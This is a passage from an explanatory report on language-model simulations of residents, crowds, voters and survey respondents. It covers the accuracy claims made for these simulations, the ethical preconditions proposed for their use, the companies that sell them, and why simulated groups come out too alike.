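| Graduation evacuation | Storms and bomb threats with 13,000 agents | Volunteer training and planning at one university | Two changes to procedures |
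| Onelink-Community | Predictions of residents' answers to survey questions | Public website | None |
| Kragerø school dropout | A scenario with a fixed outcome | None reported | None |
| WhatIf | Trial sessions with five professionals | None reported | None |

### Simulating the neighbours

Residential committees in Chinese cities deal with matters such as parking and disputes between neighbours. Chen and colleagues argue that a committee needs to know what particular residents think, because a single objection can stop a project. Their example is a ground-floor resident who blocks a lift that everyone else in the building has agreed to pay for.

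Trained fieldworkers interviewed 92 residents of one neighbourhood for about two hours each. The residents told their life stories and answered 50 questions on nine topics, including lifts, parking and volunteering. The researchers then selected the 60 residents with the clearest and most complete answers and tested whether language models could predict what each had said.

The models received a resident's life story and answers to up to ten of the questions, and predicted the answers to the other 40. When a prompt included none of the resident's answers, adding the life story raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 points across 18 models. The best model, GLM-5, exactly matched 49.7% of residents' answers when it had both life stories and earlier answers.

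The researchers also trained a much smaller model on the residents' answers to the ten questions. Each training example contained a resident's life story, their answers to some of the questions, and another question whose answer the model had to predict. The number of answers provided grew from one to nine during training, so that the model first learned to use the life story and then to combine it with other answers. This model reached 51.6%, and running the whole test cost 0.41 yuan, compared with 6.54 yuan for GLM-5.

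The saving is large, but the lead in accuracy may be partly luck. The researchers tried 720 combinations of training settings and kept the one that scored best on the test questions. Each resident gave only one interview, so nobody knows how often they would repeat their answers. If they repeated 80% of them, an accuracy of 51.6% would be a normalised accuracy of about 0.65.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on residents left out of its training. After training on 30 residents, the model matched 56.2% of the others' answers. After training on only ten, it matched 48.9%, less than the 51.2% that a larger model matched without training. The residents left out had all sat through the same interview, and the model received their life stories and some of their answers. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for neighbours whom nobody has interviewed.

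To test the model on new topics, the researchers trained it on one of the nine topics and had it predict answers on the other eight. It matched 49.5% of answers, 4.3 points more than the best untrained model. When trained on eight topics and tested on the ninth, it scored 62.8%, slightly below an untrained model's 64.1%.

On the website, an official can add residents, write a survey or have a language model draft one, and run the survey on the simulated neighbourhood. The tool then generates a report on how well residents would accept a policy, what they might object to and how to revise it. The official can use any language model and can create a resident from a short biography, so the accuracy measured in the researchers' tests may not apply.

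Chen and colleagues say that accuracy levels off near 50%, even when agents have rich life stories. Even at that accuracy, the tool is poorly suited to finding the one ground-floor neighbour who objects, because it could easily miss that person or produce several objectors who don't exist. The researchers hope the simulator will help officials ask real residents better questions rather than answer for them.

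### Dropouts by assumption

The Norwegian simulator starts with public records of buildings, schools and pupil numbers. A program then uses a European survey of living conditions to help generate an artificial population, and places it at random in the municipality's homes. Officials can click on a simulated pupil or school on a map and ask it questions.

Pupils who miss more than ten school days in a row count as dropouts. Gürcan and colleagues set up the demonstration so that every pupil from a rural area drops out, to show how the system displays such a problem. The result is therefore not evidence of why pupils in Kragerø leave school, and the researchers say they have not formally evaluated the methods.

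The language model only handles conversations between the user and the agents and does not determine what the agents do. Suppose an official asks a simulated pupil why she left school, and she replies that the bus took too long. The answer may fit her profile and sound reasonable, but she dropped out because of a line in the program that applied to all rural pupils. A better bus service would not change the simulation. An official who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the simulation supported improving the bus service.

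### Changing a simulation while it runs

WhatIf simulates 12,278 people at a graduation ceremony. Planners can move volunteers, close an exit or rewrite an announcement, and see the effects within seconds. They can also ask an agent why it took a certain route, or return to an earlier moment and try something else. To keep this fast, the program calls a small language model only when an agent's situation changes, such as when a new announcement arrives.

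Five professionals, apparently from the same team that took part in the evacuation study, tried the system. All of them worked through a tornado scenario and then planned for an attack by a gunman, and three later planned together. In the individual sessions they ran 14 simulations and made 259 changes. They usually changed something, watched what happened, questioned a few agents and tried another idea, and they rarely tested a finished plan.

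The most useful discovery came when one planner noticed that agents who needed a ramp were crossing the whole stadium, because only one exit was accessible to them. In an attack, she said, "we can't have people crossing the entire field". The team had not raised this problem in earlier tabletop exercises.

In the simulated attack, the agents unrealistically gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. The same planner questioned some of them and found that they were trying to agree with their companions before moving, which people under fire would be unlikely to do. This is direct evidence that agents that leave an ordinary ceremony realistically may not behave realistically in an emergency.

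The trial had no comparison group, so a good tabletop exercise with a detailed map might have revealed the ramp problem too. Li and colleagues say WhatIf is not meant to produce forecasts or final recommendations, and leave structured validation to future work.

### The people in the simulation

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that officials should not base important decisions on simulated populations without clear limits. Their first concern is misuse, which a more accurate simulation would make worse. They use the evacuation study as an example. A simulation that shows where a crowd is most vulnerable can help planners protect people, but it can also help an attacker do more harm. Similarly, a government could simulate immigrants to design better services for them, or to find the most effective way to deport them.

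Onelink-Community poses a milder version of this risk. Its developers want committees to know "exactly which individuals will react in which ways". A committee that expects a resident to object to a lift could visit him early and offer to reduce his share of the cost. It could just as easily use the prediction to pressure him before he has spoken to his neighbours.

Luo and colleagues' second concern is that simulations can be wrong. Officials can rarely check a prediction about a policy, because they see only what happened under the policy they chose. If they rely on an untested simulation, they can cause harm even with the best intentions.

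The first of three proposed preconditions is that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings. Suppose a simulation predicts that residents of a poor district will not use a new clinic, because past records show few visits to the old one. If the old clinic turned people away, the records reflect how it treated them, not what they wanted. Once the prediction is in an official report, later planners may take it as fact and even adjust new models to match it.

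Luo and colleagues therefore want developers to check such simulations against what the communities themselves report, and to state what the simulation cannot capture. If this is impossible, they would limit the simulation to other groups and say so prominently. But leaving a group out can also hurt it. The early evacuation simulations contained no disabled people, so they would have given a planner who relied on them no reason to consider ramps.

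The second precondition is that people should take part in simulations of themselves. The residents whom Chen and colleagues interviewed gave written consent. But the website also lets an operator add a resident by entering a name, gender, education, age and biography, and the researchers describe no step in which that person agrees. Kragerø's artificial residents do not correspond to real individuals, but a family could still find a simulated dropout living at its address. Gürcan and colleagues recognise that people might see such coincidences as breaches of privacy.

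Simulated people cannot give consent, so Luo and colleagues instead want the affected community to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, check the results against its own experience, and be able to dispute officials' interpretations. Asking people to comment on a finished simulation is not enough.

The evacuation study supports their argument that participation also improves accuracy. The researchers designed the simulation with officials, but not with the students, relatives and disabled guests whom the agents represented. A wheelchair user who had been to the ceremony could probably have told them about the ramp at the start, and a graduate's mother could have told them about the families.

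Luo and colleagues go too far when they count any difference between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the simulation. People are often wrong about what they would do, and few know how they would react to gunfire, so someone still has to find out which is right when a community and a simulation disagree.

### Who answers for a mistake

The third precondition is accountability. Suppose a city closes a bus route because a simulation predicted that few passengers would mind, and then hundreds of people can't get to work. The city can blame the developer, the developer can say the city chose the scenario, and the councillors can say they followed the evidence. A passenger who believes the decision was discriminatory may struggle to challenge it in court, because the choices that mattered are hidden in the simulation's design.

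Luo and colleagues want a public record of who commissioned a simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. They argue that the organisation that pays for a simulation should not control its validation, and that people affected by the decision should have a formal way to contest it. They also call on developers to publish and update reports on how they built each simulation and how officials have used it.

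The emergency team met part of this standard. It had authority over its own training, and it documented the changes in its after-action report, so responsibility for them was fairly clear. But the developers validated the simulation together with the officials who would use it, with no independent check.

These rules reflect a concern about democracy. A simulation might predict that closing one library will upset fewer people than closing another. This makes the choice look technical, but the council still has to decide whether the number of people upset is the right criterion. Councillors who cannot question the model's assumptions may accept its prediction, which shifts power to the people who built or commissioned the model.

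Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, because voters distrust AI and politicians don't want to be blamed for a faulty model. They think this gives the small community of developers time to agree on voluntary rules. Such rules could improve the work of careful developers, but they would not stop a hostile government or an attacker. Publishing methods openly can even make misuse easier, since a detailed report on how to simulate a stadium could help a malicious reader reproduce the simulation.

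Meeting the preconditions would also take time and money. A small town without enough of either would have to make the decision without the simulation, perhaps using last year's plan and a few people's guesses. The preconditions are easier to justify for decisions about benefits or deportation than for deciding where volunteers should stand.

### Exploration instead of forecasts

These criticisms matter most when officials treat a simulation as a forecast. In *Human-Simulation Interaction*, Chen (2026) argues that policy simulations should mainly help people explore. Chen draws on the modeller Joshua Epstein, who listed sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including explanation. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes but does not predict when the next one will strike.

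Chen also draws on a distinction that Steve Bankes made in 1993. A modeller can combine everything known about a system into one model and use it in place of the system. If too little is known to choose one model, the modeller can instead run many plausible ones and see how the conclusions change, which Bankes called exploratory modelling.

In this invented example, a team compares two ways to speed up an evacuation. The figures are the minutes each would save.

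| Assumption about the crowd | Open another exit | Add 20 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Most people go straight to an exit | 4 | 1 |
| Most people look for relatives first | 3 | 6 |
| Most people ignore the volunteers | 4 | 0 |

A team that uses the table to forecast has to decide which row is true, and if it believes the second, it will add volunteers. A team that uses it to explore can notice that the exit saves at least three minutes in every row, while the volunteers might save nothing. The exit is therefore the safer choice if nobody knows how the crowd will behave. The team can also use the table to see what it needs to find out, such as whether people in a drill follow the volunteers' directions.

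Older agent-based models, such as Schelling's, let users change a rule and compare the results. Chen argues that language-model agents encourage a different habit because they answer questions. An official who asks how tenants would respond to a housing rule gets a fluent reply and starts to judge whether it sounds right. Comparing many conditions takes more effort, and nothing in the conversation prompts the official to do it.

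If Chen is right, better accuracy alone will not solve the problem, because officials will still ask for a single answer to questions that don't have one. Chen suggests judging a simulation partly by whether it raised considerations the user had not expected. But Chen acknowledges that exploring can produce false confidence as easily as real insight, and a simulation can also surprise its user simply because it is wrong.

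### Can officials keep to exploration?

The university's director for disaster recovery said that its simulation could never include every variable and was only as good as the information the team provided. In the trial of WhatIf, planners questioned implausible behaviour.

But the same officials also used the simulation to make forecasts. One of them suggested a temporary gate in the fence behind the stage. When the researchers tested it, the simulated crowd left more slowly than with the northwest exit, so the team dropped the idea. That may have been the right decision, but it depended on a prediction about which exit would work better in an emergency. WhatIf encourages such comparisons by displaying casualty rates for different plans, even though its developers warn against using it for forecasts. Those rates depend partly on assumptions for which the developers found no good public data,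 such as how much a wound slows a person down.

Officials who use simulations to explore their options still rely on forecasts to some extent, because choosing one plan over another implies a belief that it will work better. Running many simulations can make that belief less dependent on a single run, but only if the runs differ in the ways that matter. If every agent stops to consult its friends before fleeing, a planner could simulate a thousand attacks and never see a crowd panic.

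A more practical approach is to ask whether officials can confirm a finding without the simulation. Once the planner noticed that only one exit had a ramp, anyone could check by walking round the stadium, so it no longer mattered whether the agents had behaved realistically. But the only evidence for the 23% saving comes from the simulation. The team could treat it as a reason to look into the exit, which is roughly what a feasibility review does, and then test the exit at an ordinary ceremony.

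It also matters whether a simulation is used to add a protection or to remove one. If the simulation is wrong about the exit, the university will have paid for a gate that helps less than it hoped. But moving the volunteers made little difference in the simulation, and an official who needed to save money might take this as a reason to have fewer of them. The university would then be removing a protection because of how simulated people behaved, which nobody has been able to compare with a real emergency.

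## Who sells simulated publics, and who buys them?

Universities built most of the simulations described so far, but companies now sell similar ones to retailers, banks, non-profits and political campaigns. By mid-2026 investors had valued two of the sellers, Simile and Aaru, at $1 billion or more. Most of the accuracy figures in the sellers' marketing come from their own tests, and what those tests measure varies by company.

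### Four companies

Simile has the closest links to the research, because Park and two other researchers from the study of 1,052 Americans co-founded it. It builds "agentic twins" from data about individuals, and its customers question the twins about new products or plans. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), executives can also use them to prepare for earnings calls. The customers listed on Simile's website include the telecoms company Telstra and the Brazilian bank Itaú. The polling company Gallup is a partner, and one of Simile's simulations is based on Gallup's panel of real people.

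*Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the American pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of Simile's twins in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, according to its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), and another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. Daily Research News lists CVS's investment arm among the backers, so CVS, one of Simile's best-known customers, also gains if the company's value rises.

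Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99% and offers a "confidence model" that predicts how accurate each simulation will be. These predictions could be more useful than an overall score, since accuracy varies so much between questions, but they need to be tested separately. If the model predicts 90% accuracy for each of a hundred simulations, someone has to check whether their accuracy averages 90%.

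Aaru, a New York company, gives its agents the kind of news that the people they represent would probably read. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the election forecaster Nate Silver's website, Silver Bulletin, lists McDonald's and the accounting firm EY among Aaru's customers and puts the company's valuation at $1 billion. Co-founder Cameron Fink says Aaru is faster and cheaper than polling "and still more accurate".

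The founders of Electric Twin, a London company, both worked for the British government. Ben Warner was chief data adviser to the prime minister, and Alex Cooper directed Covid-19 testing, according to Research Live's *Electric Twin raises $10m in funding round*. The company uses the answers that several thousand people have already given to predict how they would answer another question. It averages predictions from several language models and prompts. Tech.eu's *Electric Twin expands AI audience platform with $14M round* (2026) gives its total funding as $14 million. Its customers include the newspaper publisher News UK and the mobile phone company Lebara.

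*It’s kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that Artificial Societies has raised several million pounds. The company sells networks of 200 to 3,500 personas that influence each other. One of its products lets lobbying teams test positions on simulated lawmakers and regulators and get results within 24 hours. The company claims that its results reach 95% of the level at which people replicate their own answers. Elsewhere, it reports 86% accuracy in a January 2026 evaluation, against a human ceiling of 91%. These claims probably describe the same result, since 86 / 91 is about 0.95. The company's main selling point is that its personas influence each other as people do, but both claims concern survey answers and do not show this.

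### What "96% accurate" means

Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, a profile of Warner, reports that Electric Twin predicts a population's answers with 96% accuracy, 100,000 times faster than a survey. The 96% is probably rounded from 95.5%, a figure that two competitors, Artificial Societies and neuroflash, cite from Electric Twin's own tests. In those tests, Electric Twin generated answers for 11,000 British and American personas and compared them with real answers it had held out of training.

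The score is 1 minus the mean absolute error, so 95.5% means that the simulated shares were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points, not that the twins gave the right answer for 95.5% of people. In an invented example, someone who knows nothing about a question guesses that all five answers are equally popular.

| Answer | Real share | Guess | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 30% | 20% | 10 |
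| Agree | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Disagree | 15% | 20% | 5 |
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 20% | 10 |

The guess is off by 6 points on average, so it is "94% accurate". On a yes-or-no question that split 90 to 10, guessing 50 to 50 would score 60%. A buyer therefore can't interpret a score of 95.5% without seeing the questions. THESEUS, the simulated poll described earlier, would score 93.4% on this scale, although it missed by 10 points or more on several questions.

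Human survey scores are a better guide. On the same measure, neuroflash reports that opt-in online panels scored 97.5% and the research platform Prolific scored 96%. Electric Twin's average error of 4.5 points was close to Prolific's 4 but almost twice the opt-in panels' 2.5. Electric Twin also reports 92% on a stricter measure, on which people who answer the same question twice score about 94%. These results are respectable, and the company deserves credit for publishing the human figures next to its own. But it ran the tests itself, and an outsider would need the held-out answers and access to the system to repeat them.

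A July 2026 study comes closer to an outside test. Researchers led from the London School of Economics and New York University gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in Britain through seven online sampling services and compared their answers with Electric Twin's simulated ones. The questions covered household finances, grocery shopping, social media and British military intervention in Ukraine. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that the simulated results fell within the range of the human ones on most questions.

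That range could be very wide, as voting intention differed by as much as 20 points between panels. If seven panels put a party's support anywhere between 25% and 45%, a simulated figure of 27% falls within the range even if the true figure is 40%. Adding a bad panel can only widen the range, and two of the seven recruited people through Facebook and Instagram and had the poorest data. Weighting the samples by age, education and past votes reduced the differences between panels by more than 80%, so matching the weighted results would be a much harder test.

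The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their ability to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. But Electric Twin paid for the study, and both authors, including Warner, hold shares in the company. Warner nevertheless described the study as having "independent oversight".

### A poll of nobody

On 19 March 2026, the American news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, who founded a maternal health centre at the non-profit Heartland Forward. The story cited findings by Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, but did not mention that Aaru had simulated those people. After critics pointed this out, Axios described Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change. The corrected article, *Olivia Walton* (2026), still attributes the trust to "a majority of people".

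Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) presents its results as the views of "Americans" and "respondents". It discloses only in a note, where most readers wouldn't look, that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. The note also calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" and claims that the method avoids bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. Agents don't get tired, but most of the tests described earlier contradict the claim about bias.

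The majorities in the Axios story were also narrow. Of the simulated respondents, 52.6% trusted physicians and 52.1% trusted nurses, so a 3-point error could have eliminated both majorities. Verasight's simulated respondents, which ran on a different system, were off by far more than 3 points on health care questions.

In another result, nearly 60% of respondents reported complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. The respondents were agents with no such experiences, so the figure is a prediction of what people would report. Anyone planning maternity services would do better to ask mothers or consult hospital records.

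Twelve days after the interview, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) reported another of the simulated results, that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue, and attributed it to the non-profit. A disclosure in a separate note is easily lost when journalists quote single figures. The figures would be harder to misreport if each were written in the form "52.6% of simulated respondents", though this would be clumsy.

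### Aaru's election forecasts

Aaru's forecasts for the 2024 presidential election are easier to judge. On 2 November the company gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning. On the eve of the election, its model showed her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Donald Trump won all four states and the presidency.

Aaru's forecast barely favored Harris, giving her a 50.5% chance, and Silver's conventional model gave her almost the same chance that day, 48.2%. Aaru therefore did about as well as a forecast based on polls, which doesn't support Fink's claim that Aaru is more accurate than polling. Aaru has since taken down its forecast page.

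Fink said after the election that the results were "within margin of error". A poll's margin of error covers only sampling error, which a company can reduce to almost nothing by running more agents, without making its simulation any more accurate.

Aaru says its models have improved since 2024. A report it produced with EY contains two cases in which a simulation came closer than a survey to a real-world figure, but Aaru had not published those predictions in advance.

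### Simulated voters in campaigns

It is hard to tell how widely campaigns used simulated voters in the 2026 midterms. Aaru says its technology is "used to select candidates for office", Key reports, but the company gives no names. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin in the spring that if campaigns were using the method, they were keeping it "incredibly quiet". Republicans may have been more willing to use it. Campaigns have reason to keep quiet, either to protect an advantage over their opponents or to avoid embarrassment if the tool works badly.

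Simulated publics appeal to campaigns because they provide answers quickly. *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, describes a hypothetical campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. Within minutes, the manager has an answer that sounds reasonable but came from the model rather than from any voter.

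Campaigns also need to know which views go together to choose whom to approach and what to say. The article cites another finding from Bisbee and colleagues' test of ChatGPT, described earlier, in which 48% of the estimated relationships between answers differed significantly from those among real people. Nearly a third of these, or roughly 15% of all the relationships tested, pointed in the opposite direction. Newer models may do better, but a campaign that acted on a reversed relationship would approach the wrong people.

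Pollsters gave Silver Bulletin two more reasons for caution. Natalie Jackson of GQR Insights pointed to people in Arizona and Nevada who voted in 2024 for both Trump and expanded abortion rights, a combination a model might well miss. Hagner had heard that early experiments could not make simulated voters as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. If so, a campaign that tests an attack ad on simulated voters may conclude that nobody likes it.

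In Britain, a company called Prime Radiant told Key that it was building a tool for a forthcoming mayoral election. The tool would suggest topics for canvassers to raise on each street. A single street has few residents, and even fewer who have answered a survey, so the suggestions would be very hard to check before canvassers knock on doors.

Some people in the business share these doubts. James He, a co-founder of Artificial Societies, has reservations about using simulations in political campaigns and thinks candidates should talk to real people. Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. Novelli's "Fake Plastic Voters" recommends using groups of real people to learn how voters form views together.

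### Ministers made of speeches

In May 2025, the Spectator's political diarist reported that staff in Britain's Department for Education, Home Office and Cabinet Office had signed up to Nostrada (Steerpike, 2025, *Civil servants turn to AI ministers to test policy plans*). This service builds AI copies of politicians from their social media posts, press releases and speeches in parliament. Officials can try an idea on a minister's copy before taking it to the minister.

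Signing up does not show that any policy changed. The copies also learn from what ministers say in public, where they usually defend the government's position. If an official asks whether the education secretary will privately find a plan too expensive, the copy may answer as the secretary would in public.

Key cites a report that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. But sales to government have been difficult. Warner blames procurement rules, while Jon Nash of Prime Radiant says there is "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work because it lacks credibility.

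Misunderstandings about accuracy can spread to people who advise governments. A commentary from Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy repeats the mistaken claim that Park's agents predicted survey answers with 85% accuracy, though it recommends using simulations only as a starting point and continuing to consult people.

### How pollsters responded

A week after the Axios story, the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne announced that it would exclude simulated polls from its averages. The ban also covers partly simulated polls, such as one from the Public Sentiment Institute that supplemented 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) argues that simulations predict what people would say instead of asking them what they think.

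It also gives a statistical reason. If two polls each tend to miss by 3 points and their errors are independent, their average will tend to miss by only about 2.1 points (3/√2), whereas averaging two simulations that share the same 3-point error leaves that error unchanged. FiftyPlusOne also fears a feedback loop, in which simulations learn from polls that already contain simulated answers.

Pew had committed to interviewing real people, and its own tests of digital twins went badly. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, took a similar position in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. The Market Research Society, a professional body in Britain, has published reports on generative AI that cover synthetic respondents. Guidance mainly helps those who read it, but an aggregator's ban also gives pollsters a reason to keep interviewing people if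 they want to appear in its averages.

These critics have a commercial interest in the question, since Verasight and NORC both sell access to panels of human respondents. But some polling firms also have a stake in simulation. YouGov bought Yabble, an early seller of synthetic responses, in 2024, Savanta now offers virtual personas, and Gallup has a partnership with Simile.

### The case for buying

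The sellers' best argument is that the alternative is often no evidence. Warner recalls working on the British government's ten-point plan for a green industrial revolution, when many questions came up with no survey data to answer them and no time to collect any. A simulation could have given officials rough answers in minutes. It could also help a small charity that can't afford a survey, if its answer is better than the staff's own guess.

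Secrecy is another selling point. Warner argues that the Treasury can hardly ask the public about a tax change in advance, because the question could move markets. Using a simulation avoids asking the public, but it still means sending the plan to a software company. Scottish government guidance tells civil servants not to enter anything that could reveal future policy into generative AI tools.

Human surveys are also getting harder to do well. In 1997, 36% of the people Pew telephoned agreed to talk, compared with 6% in 2018, according to Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024). Online panels are cheaper, but bots can infiltrate them, and the 20-point differences in voting intention show how much results depend on the choice of panel. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* notes that such differences could lead clients to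 different decisions. A buyer should therefore compare a simulation with the survey they could afford rather than with a perfect one.

Simulations depend on the same surveys and inherit their faults, which weakens this argument. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University told Key that combining real and simulated respondents is the better-established approach and can make a small survey more informative.

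Silver, by contrast, argues that once every campaign can buy the same simulated estimates, the one that pays for interviews will know something its rivals don't. A model may estimate fairly well what young Black men who voted for Trump think, but it won't detect a change in their views until someone interviews them.

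## Why do simulated people come out too alike?

Simulated voters who share a party, an age and a home town often agree with each other where real ones would disagree. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, for instance, gave less varied answers than their human counterparts on almost every question. Part of the cause is the way programs turn a language model's probabilities into answers. The rest comes from the model itself, which learned about groups largely from what outsiders write about them and was then trained further to be a polite, well-informed assistant.

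### Disagreement within groups and between them

Statisticians measure how much opinions vary by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When a population consists of several groups, the variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance within a group is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group that supports the policy. This is 0.24 for both groups. Their averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are each 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1², or 0.01. The total variance is therefore 0.25, and 96% of the disagreement is within the groups.

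If every agent gives its group's most likely answer, all of group A supports the policy and all of group B opposes it. The table shows this case and two others, all invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Case 1: agents give the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
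| Case 2: people | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Case 2: agents give the likeliest answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3: people | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Case 3: agents answer from overly cautious probabilities | 65% | 35% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.02 |

In case 1, the agents match the overall support and the total variance exactly, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100. A pollster who checked only the first two figures would miss this error. The real gap in case 2 is also 20 points, but both groups have a majority in favour, so every agent answers in favour and the gap disappears. Always taking the likeliest answer can therefore exaggerate group differences on one question and erase them on another. In case 3, the members of each group disagree too much and the groups are too alike.

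### Why Pew and Verasight found opposite errors

Case 1 resembles the exaggerated group differences that Smith and colleagues at Pew found, and case 3 resembles the overly moderate parties in Verasight's THESEUS. One hypothesis is that Pew's twins each gave a single answer, usually the likeliest, while THESEUS averaged probabilities that were not extreme enough. Testing this would require running both methods with the same model, personas and questions.

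Verasight's first experiment fits the hypothesis. The model chose one answer per persona, and Morris and colleagues recall that it overstated the share of people on both sides of the zoning question because almost no agent answered "don't know". If a fifth of every group would give an answer but another answer is more common in each group, a model that always picks the most likely answer will never pick the less common one.

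A later result seems to contradict this, but random errors may explain it. In Verasight's fourth report, Morris and Leff again had the model choose single answers and found that it underestimated common answers and overestimated rare ones. When an answer's real share was 10 points higher, its simulated share was only 8.2 points higher on average. This slope of 0.82 equals the correlation between the real and simulated shares multiplied by the ratio of the simulated spread to the real spread. If the correlation was 0.7, the simulated shares were spread about 17% more widely than the real ones (0.82 / 0.7 = 1.17). Large random errors can therefore produce the same slope as excessive caution.

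The results from THESEUS are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Overly cautious probabilities should have made every group that leans strongly one way look too moderate, including Black voters, young people and graduates, but Morris and colleagues found no such problem in those three groups. The parties may differ because separate statistical models predicted each agent's party, ideology and past vote, whereas race, age and education came straight from census records. If those predictions were not well coordinated, the program would have created too many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats, making the parties look more moderate than they are.

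Differences in the questions and models used could also explain the conflict. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. On some questions they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. Sometimes two models distorted the same group in different ways on the same question.

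Overall, the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. That is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows the average without running the survey. But the result is still worrying for anyone who buys simulated respondents to learn how groups differ, especially as the models rarely identified which groups differed most.

### Descriptions from outside

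People who write online about their work or their children seldom begin by stating their race or age. When a text does name a group, the writer may well be an outsider. A model asked to speak as a member of that group may therefore reproduce what outsiders think its members are like.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using 3,200 people and four models from 2023. Members of 16 groups answered open questions as themselves, and other people answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers used six measures of similarity to see whether each model's answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the imagined ones.

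For one question, which asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per group. The simulated White person was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them, the person with impaired vision in 18 and the non-binary person in 16. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border fully, though a blind person's views on immigration may have nothing to do with eyesight.

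The problem was smaller when the question was not about the group itself. On political questions, the simulated White person was closer to the imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, Wang and colleagues found no such effect. They also replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, which usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black men and women. This supports the explanation, because online text includes its author's name more often than the author's race.

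Models take a similar shortcut with party labels. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had 18 models predict Americans' views on policy. The models relied heavily on each person's party, with much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. A model that used only party would miss all the disagreement among Republicans that comes from age, religion or income. The models were considerably less accurate for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans, whose race and party suggest opposite stereotypes. Stereotypes describe hard-to-survey people worst, yet companies often promote simulation as a way to reach them.

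### How tuning narrows the answers

Wang and colleagues also blame the way models learn from text, since it rewards them for producing the likelier words. This explanation is only partly convincing. In the first stage of training, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If 60% of writers answer yes and the model gives yes a probability *q*, the average penalty is:

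−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

The expected loss is lowest, at 0.67, when *q* is exactly 0.6, and rises to 1.85 when *q* is 0.99. Learning from text therefore discourages a model from turning a modest majority into near-certainty.

Training on human ratings instead pushes a model toward always giving the answer most raters prefer. Suppose raters prefer yes 60% of the time and no the rest of the time. A model that answers yes with probability *q* matches their preference 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) of the time, which is highest when *q* is 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits this narrowing but does not remove it.

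*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) documented the change in early models. The researchers asked nine models 1,498 Pew survey questions and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answers with the real answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means the two distributions match perfectly. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model (one trained only to continue text), with the tuned model text-davinci-003.

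| Group | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model usually put more than 99% of the probability on one answer. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which is exaggerated even for Democrats. It matched all four groups less well than the base model did, but the drop was smallest for liberals and richer people. Its answers had narrowed to the most common views of liberals and moderates, so its political slant and its lack of variety were partly the same problem.

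The slant may come from the people who rated the answers. OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that resembled the raters described in one of the company's papers, who were mostly young and had degrees. However, Santurkar and colleagues caution that the raters of the commercial models are not publicly known. The slant also varied by topic, and even the liberal-leaning models expressed conservative views on religion. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually helped a little but did not eliminate any of the gaps between groups.

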